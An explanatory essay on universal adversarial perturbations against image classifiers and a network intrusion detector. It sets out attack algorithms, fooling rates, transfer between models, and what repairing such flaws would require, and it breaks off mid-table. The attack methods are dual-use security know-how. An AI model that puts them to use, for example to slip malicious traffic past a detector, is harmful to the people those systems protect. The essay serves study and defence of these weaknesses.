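# Universal adversarial attacks on pattern-recognition systems, and whether class breaks can be repaired

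## What a class break is, and what counts as one for a trained recogniser

A class break is a security failure in which a single attack defeats every system of a given kind, including systems the attacker never studied. The term comes from computer security, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explains it in *Class Breaks*, a short essay for Edge.org from around the turn of 2017. One of his examples is a flaw in an operating system that lets an attacker take remote control of every computer running it. Another is a flaw in internet-connected webcams and video recorders that lets an attacker add them to a botnet, a large group of hijacked machines controlled by one person.

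Systems that learn to recognise patterns (in pictures, sound, files, text or board positions) can fail in this way too, because one crafted input sometimes fools many models. We need experiments to find out how often that happens and whether anyone can repair the flaw afterwards. A strict definition of a class break helps in interpreting those experiments, since people use "universal" to mean several different things.

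### One lock, or every lock of a design

Schneier explains class breaks using door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the attacker has to start again at the next door, where he may fail even if the lock has the same design. Hotels now use electronic locks, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one design can make a key card that opens every door with that lock. If he publishes his software, anybody can make the card. And if the locks are on the internet, he could open them all at once without visiting the hotel.

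Automation means that the attacker writes the attack as software once and can then run it unattended, so attacking the thousandth victim takes hardly more effort than attacking the second. Action at a distance means that he need not be near the target, which removes much of the risk of getting caught. People who lack the skill to find the flaw can also run the software. This may be the most awkward property for a defender, who can no longer estimate the number of possible attackers by counting the people who have that skill.

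In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader signing as PJ objected that physical locks had class breaks long before computers did. Liquid nitrogen and a hammer will defeat padlocks in general, but somebody has to carry the nitrogen to each one. PJ concluded that the real difference is automation, and that a weakness shared by a whole class is much less worrying if exploiting it can't be automated. That seems right, and it matters a good deal for attacks on recognisers, because some can be automated and others have to be carried out by hand against each target.

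Schneier also borrows a distinction from insurance. Burglaries and fires strike a few houses in a neighbourhood each year, while a flood or an earthquake strikes all of them or none. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses, and each has a 1% chance of being burgled this year, independently of the rest. About ten will be burgled, and more than twenty would be very unusual. Now suppose the town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that ruins all 1,000 houses. The average is still ten houses a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there is no flood, so the town can learn almost nothing about its exposure from a clean record. Insurers can cover both kinds of risk, but they have to treat them differently. Schneier worries that computers turn risks like burglary into risks like flooding. He suggests that driverless cars may be much safer than human drivers for a time, then suddenly lose that advantage.

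He acknowledges that the comparison fails in one respect. Unlike floods, attackers examine the defences, look for class breaks, and exploit any they find repeatedly until somebody fixes it.

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), Schneier was more cautious about how far attacks on trained models can be automated. Even with reusable tools, he wrote, a hacker has to break into computers one at a time, and so has to choose targets. Code-breaking scales far better, because an eavesdropper who can break a cipher can collect all the traffic and decrypt it at leisure. He placed attacks on learned models somewhere between the two. The attacker uses the system as its makers intended, which is safer than breaking into a network. These attacks scale less well than code-breaking, and he expected there to be many more kinds of learned model than encryption algorithms. He made this guess about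 scaling without measurements, and it depends on how alike separately trained models turn out to be.

### The vocabulary of attacks on recognisers

A recogniser is any trained model that maps an input to a label, a score or a verdict. An example is the phone software that collects all the photographs of a dog. Training sets a recogniser's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds. A typical image recogniser computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score.

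An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed so that a recogniser gets it wrong but a person would not. A spammer might, for instance, change a few words in a junk email so that the filter lets it through, while the reader still sees an advertisement for pills. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces some of the earliest adversarial examples, against simple spam filters, to work published in 2004. Examples against deep neural networks for image classification followed in 2013.

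Researchers limit how much an attacker may change the input, because an attack without a limit would prove nothing: the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a bus. They call this limit the perturbation budget and measure it with a norm, which combines many changes into one number. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. A digital photograph stores each colour of each pixel as a value from 0 to 255, so a budget of $8/255$ lets the attacker change a 120 to a 128 but not to a 129, and he may change every pixel by this much at once. Many papers treat changes within $8/255$ as invisible to people. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the size of the whole alteration as the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so a large change in one place leaves less of the budget for changes elsewhere.

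White-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows. White-box access to a recogniser means mainly that the attacker can see its parameters, as with a model that anyone may download. An online service that accepts a picture and returns a label gives its users only black-box access. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge, including the training data and the design of the model. They grant that this is a very strong assumption and justify it as a test against the worst case. Many real situations fall in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters, and their catalogue classes these as "gray-box".

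A black-box attacker, who cannot look inside the target model, can develop his attack on a surrogate, a model he owns and uses in place of the target. The surrogate helps him only if the attack transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against a model he did not use to build it. For example, a spammer who cannot look inside a mail provider's filter can train a filter on his own inbox, adjust his message until it gets past that filter, and then send it to the provider's customers. The attack has transferred if the message gets past the provider's filter too.

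### Three ways for an attack to be general

An attack may be general across inputs, so that the same change causes an error whether it is added to a picture of a dog or a kettle. It may be general across models, so that one altered picture causes errors in recognisers that different people trained. Or it may be general across tasks or products, as when a pattern that causes errors in a shop's produce scanner also causes them in the number-plate reader in the car park.

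Products from different companies may contain the same model, so an attack that works on several products may not generalise across models. If a doorbell camera and a baby monitor share a model, for example, an attack that works on both exposes all their owners, but its success on the second device adds no evidence about how similar different models are.

The following invented example shows generality across inputs and across models in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each model. Three models each label four photographs correctly. An attacker then tries each of two finished perturbations, P and Q, on every photograph. A letter in a cell means that adding that perturbation to the row's photograph makes the column's model mislabel it.

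| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | P | – | – |
| Kettle | P | – | – |
| Bus | P, Q | Q | Q |
| Apple | P | – | – |

P fills a column of the table, so it is universal across inputs but fails against models B and C. Q fills a row, because every model misclassifies the altered bus, but it has no effect on the other photographs. A seller could truthfully advertise a 100% success rate for P (on model A) and say that Q fools every model tested (on one picture). Over the whole table, P succeeds in 4 of 12 cells and Q in 3.

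In symbols, let $x_i$ be one of $n$ inputs, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_j$ one of $m$ models, and $\delta$ the change that the attacker adds. The attack success rate over the table is

$$S(\delta)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[f_j(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. (An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer would count only that answer.) A single average can still hide a lot. A rate of 50% might mean that half of the models fail on everything and the other half never fail, in which case a defender can switch to a model from the sound half. It might equally mean that every model fails on half of the inputs, and then switching gains nothing.

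### A method that works everywhere is not yet a key card

The $\delta$ in the formula has no subscript because the same change goes into every cell. Many published attacks instead use a procedure that computes a fresh change $\delta_{ij}$ for each input and each model, and their papers report how often the procedure succeeds. Such a method can fill all twelve cells of the invented table, but with twelve different perturbations, and the perturbation for the dog on model A may have no effect on the kettle or on model B.

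Only the finished input, or the finished change that an attacker can add to any input, is a class break in the full sense. Like the key card, it can be used without further skill, computing or knowledge of the particular door. The method for producing it is closer to PJ's liquid nitrogen, because it exposes a weakness that the whole class shares, but somebody has to apply it to each target. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "functional attack" for one that the attacker optimises for a whole set of data instead of one data point.

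The size of the class also matters, but claims often omit it. If a million phones run model A, P is a class break against a million phones even though it fails on B and C. A class can be every copy of one model or every model trained for the same task, but claiming a break of the second kind of class is a much larger claim and needs much more evidence.

A recent attack called RisingAttacK is a useful test case because the claims made for it were so broad. In July 2025 a North Carolina State University press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, called the technique "effective at manipulating all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems". The Swiss computing magazine PCtipp repeated this in *Computer-Vision-Systeme sind manipulierbar* as "alle gängigen" (all the common ones). The summary at the top of TechRadar's *Hackers could one day use novel visual techniques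 to manipulate what AI sees* went further and said the attack fooled models used in cars, cameras and medical diagnosis. A quick reader could take these claims to describe a class break of machine vision.

The research itself is careful and much narrower. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations of the Right Singular Vectors*, set themselves a harder problem than making a model err. They wanted to dictate the top of its ranking: for a picture of a dog, say, the model should return "car", "tree" and "table" as its three best guesses, in that order. With $K$ target labels $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and $\ell(x)_t$ for the score of label $t$ on picture $x$, the attacker looks for the smallest $\delta$ such that

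$$\ell(x+\delta)_{t_1}>\ell(x+\delta)_{t_2}>\dots>\ell(x+\delta)_{t_K}>\text{the score of every other label}.$$

The scores depend on the pixels in too complicated a way for a formula to solve this directly, so the method works in small steps. At each step it computes the Jacobian, a large grid of numbers giving how much each label's score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. For such small changes the problem is approximately linear. The method then combines the grid with the required ranking and uses singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra, to pick out the few directions of change in the picture that affect the ranking. (These directions are the "right singular vectors" of the title.) It finds the mixture of them that produces the ranking with the smallest change to the picture, alters the picture, and repeats the calculation, 30 or 60 times in all.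 A picture in these tests consists of about 150,000 numbers, but when the attacker wants a single false label, the method only has to search for a mixture of six directions.

Every number in that grid is computed from one model's parameters at one picture. If either changes, the grid and the directions change too, and the method has to be run again. RisingAttacK therefore produces $\delta_{ij}$, a perturbation specific to one picture and one model.

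Paniagua and colleagues tested it on four image classifiers, whose designs date from 2016 to 2021, with white-box access. They used 1,000 photographs that all four models already labelled correctly, taken from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. With five random lists of targets and seven values of $K$, this made 140,000 attack problems at each of two computing budgets. These are the results at 60 steps for one false label and for thirty false labels in a fixed order. The pixel change is the largest change to any value, averaged over successful attacks and converted here to units on the scale of 255.

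| Model | Success, 1 label | Pixel change | Seconds per image | Success, 30 labels | Pixel change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 66.4% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 40.7% | 26.8 | 20.3 |
| ViT-B | 93.9% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 95.3% | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| DEiT-B | 97.9% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 51.5% | 20.5 | 43.4 |

For a single false label, the attack succeeds about as completely as an attack can, with changes far below the usual visibility threshold of 8 steps. NC State's press release quoted Wu as saying that the technique can influence a system's ability to see any of its "top 20 or 30 targets". With 30 targets, the average change exceeds the threshold on all four models, and with 20 it stays below the threshold only on ResNet-50 and DEiT-B.

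Paniagua and colleagues report no trial in which they tried a perturbation made for one model on another, or added one made for one photograph to a different photograph, and the headline needs that kind of evidence. They do point out that other researchers use white-box attacks as a starting point for transferable ones, and a stronger starting point might well help later attacks transfer. They also ran the whole test on image files, without a camera or a vehicle.

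A finished input has advantages over a program that must be rerun for each picture, even if a rerun takes only a second or so. The NC State team has put its program online, so people who couldn't have written it can use it. The four models in the test came with published parameters from a public software library, and a company that installs such a model unchanged gives every attacker white-box access. But the attacker still needs the exact picture in advance and a way to insert the altered version between the camera and the model. In NC State's own medical example, a hacker installs code on an X-ray machine. Someone who can do that has already broken into the computer and has simpler options. In his 2020 essay, Schneier imagined an intruder who just swaps the stored labels for "gun" and "turtle", which is far easier than perturbing an image and would work against a perfectly robust model.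 A finished input avoids these obstacles, because an attacker can prepare it before he knows what the camera will see and give it to someone who doesn't understand how it works.

### What "repaired" would have to mean

In Schneier's account, attackers carry on until somebody fixes the vulnerability. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually do this by finding the faulty lines and correcting them. A recogniser's mistake is spread over its parameters, so there may be no faulty line to find. A claim of repair therefore has to rest on how the system behaves under attack, and that behaviour has to meet three conditions.

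The known input has to fail, which is easy to achieve but does very little on its own. A hotel can block the number of the published key card, but the attacker can use the same flaw to make a card with another number that same day.

A repair also has to make the attack's variants fail. For a recogniser, these include the same pattern shifted, rescaled or recoloured and, more importantly, new patterns made by rerunning the original method from a different starting point. If a developer trains a model to ignore one perturbation and a rerun produces another that works equally well, the developer has fixed only one instance of the vulnerability.

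The hardest requirement is that the attack must take much more effort than before, even for an attacker who knows about the fix. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues explain that defences must be tested against such attacks because the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Schneier observed in 2020 that defences regularly failed soon after publication. He compared the field to cryptography in the 1990s and expected the science to settle down in the same way.

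There is no agreed figure for "much more". A fix may force the attacker to use more computing time or expertise, query the target more often, make a larger and more visible change to the input, or get white-box access where black-box access used to be enough. Reports should state what the attack required before and after the fix. Few people would call it a repair if the attacker's work rose from one minute to two, but most would if it rose from a minute to a year. Some fixes may leave each model breakable but force the attacker to start afresh on every one, which matters especially for class breaks. Such a fix would not make the models safe, but it would be a real gain for the owners of a million devices, provided those devices do not all contain the same model.

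A defence can also make a system worse at handling ordinary inputs. A filter that rejects every email, for example, passes all three parts of the test. Vassilev and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and say that training a model on attacks, one of the defences they consider most promising, lowers its accuracy. Any claim of repair therefore also needs to report how well the repaired system performs on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

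## How one perturbation fools a recogniser on most inputs

A universal perturbation is a single change that causes a recogniser to make errors on most pictures, including ones the attacker has never seen. The simplest kind of recogniser shows why such a change can exist.

### Many small changes, one large shift

A linear classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the products to get a score, $w\cdot x$. Suppose that a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "no dog". An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ does best to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, each by the full $\varepsilon$. In symbols, $\delta=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the new score is

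$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

The last term doesn't contain $x$, so the attacker can compute it in advance, and it lowers every picture's score by the same amount.

Let every weight be $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and let $\varepsilon$ be 1, the smallest change possible in a digital photograph. With ten input values, the score drops by $10\times 0.01=0.1$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its score drops by about 1,505. Scores also vary more from picture to picture when there are more values, so the drop has to be compared with that spread. Suppose that each value lies about 50 above or below its average, independently of the others. The deviations then partly cancel, so with $n$ values the spread of the scores is about $50\times 0.01\times\sqrt{n}$, which grows only with the square root of $n$.

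| Input values | Drop in every score | Usual spread of scores | Drop divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 150,528 | 1,505 | 194 | 7.8 |

With ten values almost no dog changes its label, and with 150,528 practically every dog does. Random noise of the same size achieves very little. If the attacker adds or subtracts 1 at random, the effects cancel and the score of the large picture moves by only about 4. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are alike, so the spread could be wider than in this example and the last figure smaller.)

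In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this calculation to argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such parts are easier to train. In one test, a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. When the team changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read digits altered this much, although the change is easy to see.

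The attack behind that 99% reversed its perturbation's sign according to the digit, pushing 3s towards 7 and 7s towards 3, so the perturbation wasn't universal. A universal perturbation pushes every input the same way. In the dog example, every picture ends up labelled "no dog", which is correct for the pictures without a dog. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that one fixed vector can therefore fool at most half the inputs of a linear classifier with two equally common classes. With 1,000 equally common labels, a perturbation that sends every picture to a single label makes 999 in 1,000 wrong, so the limit hardly matters.

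### The algorithm of 2016

In a deep network, the direction that lowers a score differs from picture to picture, so the attacker can't simply read it off the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found a way to build one perturbation out of many pictures. They looked for a $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big]\ge r,$$

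where $x$ is a natural image drawn at random, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $r$ is the wanted fooling rate. This rate counts changed labels, so a picture that the network had wrong and now gets right counts as fooled too. "Universal" is also a matter of degree. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, remarks that strictly speaking the name ought to include both parameters.

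The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start with $\delta=0$ and a sample of images.
2. Take the next image $x_i$ and add the current $\delta$. If this already changes the label, move on.
3. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra push that takes the altered image across a decision boundary, the surface on which two labels tie for the highest score:
$$\Delta_i=\arg\min_s\|s\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x_i+\delta+s)\neq f(x_i).$$
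4. Add $\Delta_i$ to $\delta$. If the sum exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that doesn't.
5. Go through the sample as often as necessary, and stop when the share of fooled images exceeds $r$.

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10, the replacement in step 4 cuts back any value that has changed by more than 10. This can undo an earlier success, as can a push meant for another image, so one pass is seldom enough. The loop is not guaranteed to make progress. If each image needed a push in an unrelated direction, the pushes would use up the budget without producing a perturbation that works on most images.

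Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited their perturbations to an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 10 (slightly above the 8 that many researchers treat as invisible) or an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000. Each limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average photograph. They built each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet images, ten per category, and tested it on 50,000 others.

| Network | Fooling rate, $\ell_2$ budget | Fooling rate, $\ell_\infty$ budget |
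|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates on the images used for building were within 2.5 percentage points of these, so the perturbations hadn't merely been memorising their sample. For GoogLeNet, even a sample of 500 images, fewer than one per category, gave a perturbation that fooled over 30% of the test images. In the terms of the earlier invented table, such a perturbation fills most of a column. (Some also worked on networks that the attackers hadn't used to build them, which is a different kind of generality.)

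When the team shuffled the sample and ran the loop again, they got a different perturbation for the same network. The normalised inner product of any two (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was at most 0.1. GoogLeNet gave most of the fooled images one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm doesn't specify a target. This resembles the linear classifier, where one perturbation moves every input to the same side of the boundary.

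### Why such directions exist: the shape of the boundaries

On CaffeNet, a random vector of $\ell_2$ norm 2,000 fooled only 10% of the images, while a universal perturbation of the same size fooled 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would have to be about ten times larger to fool most of them. They concluded that the decision boundaries near different images must have something in common.

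To find out what, they computed the smallest perturbation that would fool the recogniser on each of many images. This perturbation points straight at the nearest boundary, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces there. They collected these vectors in a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, the technique RisingAttacK uses to find its few useful directions. The singular values fell off faster than they do for random vectors, which means that a small set of directions describes how most of the boundaries face. They then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 directions and added it to new images. It fooled the recogniser on 38% of them, nearly four times as many as ordinary noise did, but less than half as many as the optimised perturbation.

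Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to explain the rest in their 2017 analysis. They first assumed that the boundary near each image is flat. They proved that if these flat pieces face in directions that lie in a space of dimension $m$, some vector with a length proportional to $\sqrt{m}$ fools the recogniser on most images when the attacker may either add or subtract it. In deep networks, $m$ is too large for this result to account for perturbations as small as those they had found.

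Curvature does better. Imagine standing in a room, one metre from the nearest wall. If the wall is flat and endless, you can walk parallel to it forever without touching it. If the room is round with a radius of 50 metres, the same walk ends at the wall after about 10 metres ($\sqrt{50^2-49^2}$). An image in a region whose boundary bends around it can likewise leave that region by moving sideways. When the boundaries near most images bend this way along the same $m$ directions, with curvature at least $\kappa$, one perturbation takes most images across. Its length is roughly

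$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

taking the distance to the nearest boundary as 1, so stronger curvature makes a smaller perturbation sufficient.

In the supporting experiment, the team measured curvature around 100 training images in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories), and kept the directions in which the boundary curved most on average. Random vectors from the space of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. The 2016 algorithm reached a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the space of boundary-facing directions did much worse. The high-curvature space contains many different perturbations, which helps explain why training a network on a handful of them gave it little protection.

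It is still one small network with ten labels. For CaffeNet, a larger network, the published evidence consists of cross-sections of the decision boundary, which bends strongly along universal perturbations and hardly at all along random directions.

### What the perturbation does inside the network

A recogniser computes its answer in layers, and a perturbation that greatly disturbs an early layer may disrupt all the later ones. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, based an attack on this idea. If $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of a layer's output at picture $x$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes that output by approximately $J(x)\delta$. They looked for the $\delta$ within the budget that maximises $\sum_j\|J(x_j)\delta\|_q^q$, the summed disturbance over a batch of pictures $x_j$. The solution is a generalised singular vector of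 all the pictures' Jacobians stacked into one matrix. For 64 pictures and one layer of VGG-19, this matrix would fill about 30 terabytes, so they used the power method, which finds the vector by repeated multiplication without storing the matrix.

With those 64 pictures and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10, Khrulkov and Oseledets's best perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 52% of 50,000 test images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet50 on 44%. Sixteen pictures were enough to fool VGG-19 on 56%, whereas they estimated that the 2016 algorithm needed about 3,000 for similar rates. The most effective perturbations came from early layers and looked like a mesh of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these perturbations overwhelm the network's edge detection. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly how the patterns look.

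The amount of disturbance doesn't fully determine the fooling rate either. In VGG-19, the layer that gave a 60% fooling rate had a singular value of 785, while a later layer with a singular value of 3,064 gave 52%. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) uses the same method but limits how many input values the attacker may change.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that, for the network, the perturbation carries strong features of one label and the image acts as noise. This reverses the usual view of the perturbation as noise on top of the image.

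They fed VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 labels each time. They then measured how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with those for the image and with those for the perturbation. To check the method, they added together pairs of ordinary photographs. When the network gave the sum the label of one of the two, the sum's scores correlated more strongly with that photograph's scores in 96% of cases. With moderate random noise added to a photograph, the scores for the sum still correlated at 0.91 with those for the photograph. With a universal perturbation built to produce the label "sea lion", that correlation fell almost to zero, and the scores for the sum correlated with those for the perturbation instead.

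The universal perturbation dominated less when the attacker hadn't chosen a target. With image-specific perturbations, the photograph's own scores remained the stronger influence even though the label changed. Such a perturbation seems to form its misleading features only in combination with its image, which fits how hard it is to reuse on other images.

If the image is only background, an attacker should be able to build the perturbation on almost any pictures. Indeed, perturbations built on photographs from three other collections did almost as well on ImageNet as those built on ImageNet itself. On ResNet-152, for example, perturbations built on Pascal VOC, one of these collections, changed the label of 79% of the test images and made the network label 65% as the chosen target. Plain white pictures and random noise worked less well as backgrounds. Real photographs evidently contribute something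 that noise doesn't, even though the image may behave like noise in the correlations.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, further support this account but also complicate it. They built targeted perturbations for ten broad ImageNet classes and, after magnifying them, found recognisable dog and cat heads, birds and car outlines. When they tested small, randomly chosen squares of the perturbations separately, the most effective were those in which a person could most easily recognise the target class. The universal perturbations still had some effect when shifted across the picture, whereas image-specific ones fell to chance level once the shift exceeded eight pixels.

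They then trained new models on pictures whose labels matched only the perturbation, and tested them on ordinary pictures. If a perturbation contains real information about what birds look like to a network, a model trained this way should recognise real birds. Models trained on image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, while those trained on universal ones reached only 23.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy also tended to fall as each perturbation had to work on more images, from 74.5% for one image to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. So a universal perturbation carries features of its target, but it seems to rely on a narrow set of them that work against any background.

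The accounts based on boundaries and on features are probably compatible. They coincide in the linear classifier, because the perturbation copies the signs of the weights, and the weights are the pattern that the classifier responds to. Jetley, Lord and Torr connect the two accounts for deep networks as well in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018). As Zhang and colleagues read the paper, it argues that universal perturbations exploit highly curved directions to act like features of a class. Zhang and colleagues themselves think that features are a sufficient explanation without curvature.

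### Later ways of building them

Most later attacks don't search for the smallest push for each image. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker draws 32 random images at each of 1,000 steps and moves $\delta$ along their average gradient, the direction in which a small change to $\delta$ helps most. The attacker then projects $\delta$ back within the size limit. They also cap the reward for each image, so images already fooled by a good margin stop influencing the result. Other attackers train a generator, a second network whose output is the perturbation.

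Attackers often lack the target's training images, so several teams have developed methods that don't need them. Fast feature fool, one of the earliest, searches for a perturbation that activates every layer of the network as strongly as possible. Another method trains a network to produce artificial substitutes for the missing images. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using published figures, and those given here are for VGG-16.

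| Method | Training images? | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm of 2016 | Yes | 78.3% |
| Generator | Yes | 83.7% |
| Averaged gradients | Yes | 94.3% |
| Fast feature fool | No | 47.1% |
| Artificial stand-in images | No | 71.6% |
| Averaged gradients on unrelated photographs | No | 92.2% |

Lack of training data limited the early methods but, on this network at least, hardly limits the latest ones. Zhang and colleagues also mention class-discriminative perturbations, which target only chosen classes. An attacker might prefer these because a recogniser that fails on everything is soon noticed. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also lists universal attacks for speech recognition, speaker recognition and text.

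All the fooling rates so far come from network designs of 2016 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how a current image model would do. RisingAttacK fooled vision transformers, a newer design, but only with a separate perturbation for each picture.

### Perturbations that survive handling

An attacker who can't edit the image file directly might stick a transparent film on the camera lens, where it could sit at a slight angle and look paler in the rain. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that ordinary universal perturbations work poorly under such changes and built others that work well despite them.

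Their method optimises over the images and the distortions together. At each step it distorts the perturbation in 738 random ways, averages the results over a batch of images and improves the perturbation, until its estimated robustness reaches the target. The number 738 comes from a statistical bound. Estimating a proportion to within $\psi$ with probability $1-\phi$ requires $\frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$ samples, and they set both $\psi$ and $\phi$ to 0.05.

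The figures below are for Inception-v3 on ImageNet. Each is the share of randomly distorted copies of the perturbation that still fooled the network on more than a set proportion of images, so it is not a fooling rate.

| Distortion of the perturbation | Ordinary | Simple robust method | Xu and Singh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Shift up to 2 pixels each way | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
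| Scaling, rotation, brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| The above, plus shift and shear | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

The simple method, plain gradient descent over random distortions, already gets most of the improvement. Xu and Singh's low scores for shifted ordinary perturbations are compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that universal perturbations survive shifts, because a perturbation can keep some of its effect and still fall below Xu and Singh's threshold. Park and colleagues measured how much of the effect was left, while Xu and Singh counted only the copies that stayed above the threshold.

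Attackers may not know in advance how the perturbation will be distorted. Xu and Singh therefore also trained with a general mixture of spatial, colour and frequency distortions, and report that the resulting perturbation held up against fog effects and JPEG compression, which were not used in training. They had no equipment for printing transparent stickers, so the image results are all simulations.

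### A universal perturbation for network traffic

Intrusion detection systems watch the connections on a network and label each one benign or malicious. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the 2020 one, attacked such a detector in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*. It was trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards for its decisions. The detector describes each connection, or flow, by 76 numbers, such as packet counts and durations, scaled between 0 and 1.

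Pixels can take any value, but these numbers depend on each other. The attack may change only five of them directly: the number of packets in each direction, the total bytes in each direction, and the duration. It then recalculates the figures that follow from these, such as packets per second, and leaves the rest unchanged.

The loop is much like the one from 2016. It goes through 600 sample flows, skips those whose label has already changed, computes a push for each of the others and projects the perturbation back into the budget. It differs in how it chooses the push. For each flow, the attack runs ten searches for an adversarial example, picks the one farthest inside the wrong region, and moves in the direction that would take it farther still. A perturbation that carries a flow well past the boundary should also work for similar flows.

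At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.04, the detector missed about 20% of malicious flows. At 0.09 it missed 72%, and its overall accuracy was 73%. An older universal attack did equally well at 0.09 but worse at most other budgets. On two other traffic datasets, the new attack produced miss rates of about 43% and 78%.

A fixed vector can fool a two-label detector on only half the inputs, but this limit doesn't matter to an intruder, who just needs malicious flows to pass as benign. The result also shows that a universal perturbation doesn't always need thousands of dimensions, since five adjustable numbers were enough here. However, each number was allowed to change more. A budget of 0.09 lets a single feature change by 9% of its full range, which could mean a great many extra packets if a few enormous flows set that range.

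The attackers had white-box access and altered stored records of flows, not live traffic. A real intruder would have to produce the same numbers by padding, splitting or delaying packets while the connection still served its purpose. Two of the five numbers describe return traffic from the other machine, and the intruder may have much less control over that.

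## Why an attack works on models it was not built for

Some universal perturbations transfer well to models that the attacker did not use to build them. The perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on VGG-19 in 2016 fooled each of their five other networks on more than half of the test images. Several attacks published in 2026 hardly transferred, even between models that do the same job. An example with two linear classifiers shows what determines whether a perturbation transfers.

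### The angle between two models

Suppose that two people each train a linear classifier to detect dogs, one with weights $w_1$ and the other with weights $w_2$. An attacker who has only the first model pushes a picture a distance $\varepsilon$ straight against $w_1$, because that lowers the first model's score fastest. The second model's score changes by

$$w_2\cdot\Big(-\varepsilon\frac{w_1}{\|w_1\|}\Big)=-\varepsilon\,\|w_2\|\cos\theta,$$

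where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the two sets are equally long, the cosine is also the share of the damage that carries over to the second model.

The large photograph in the earlier example had 150,528 values, and every weight was $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. Changing every value by 1 against the sign of its weight is a push of length $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$. The weights have length 3.88, so the first model's score drops by the product of the two lengths, 1,505. If a second model's weights are the same size but match the first model's signs at only 65% of the values, the cosine between the two sets of weights is $0.65-0.35=0.3$, and the same push lowers the second score by about 452. If the signs match at exactly half of the values, the cosine is 0 and the second score doesn't change.

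The last column below assumes that scores follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread as before, 194.

| Direction of the push | Cosine with second model | Drop in its score | Drop divided by spread | Dogs the second model misses |
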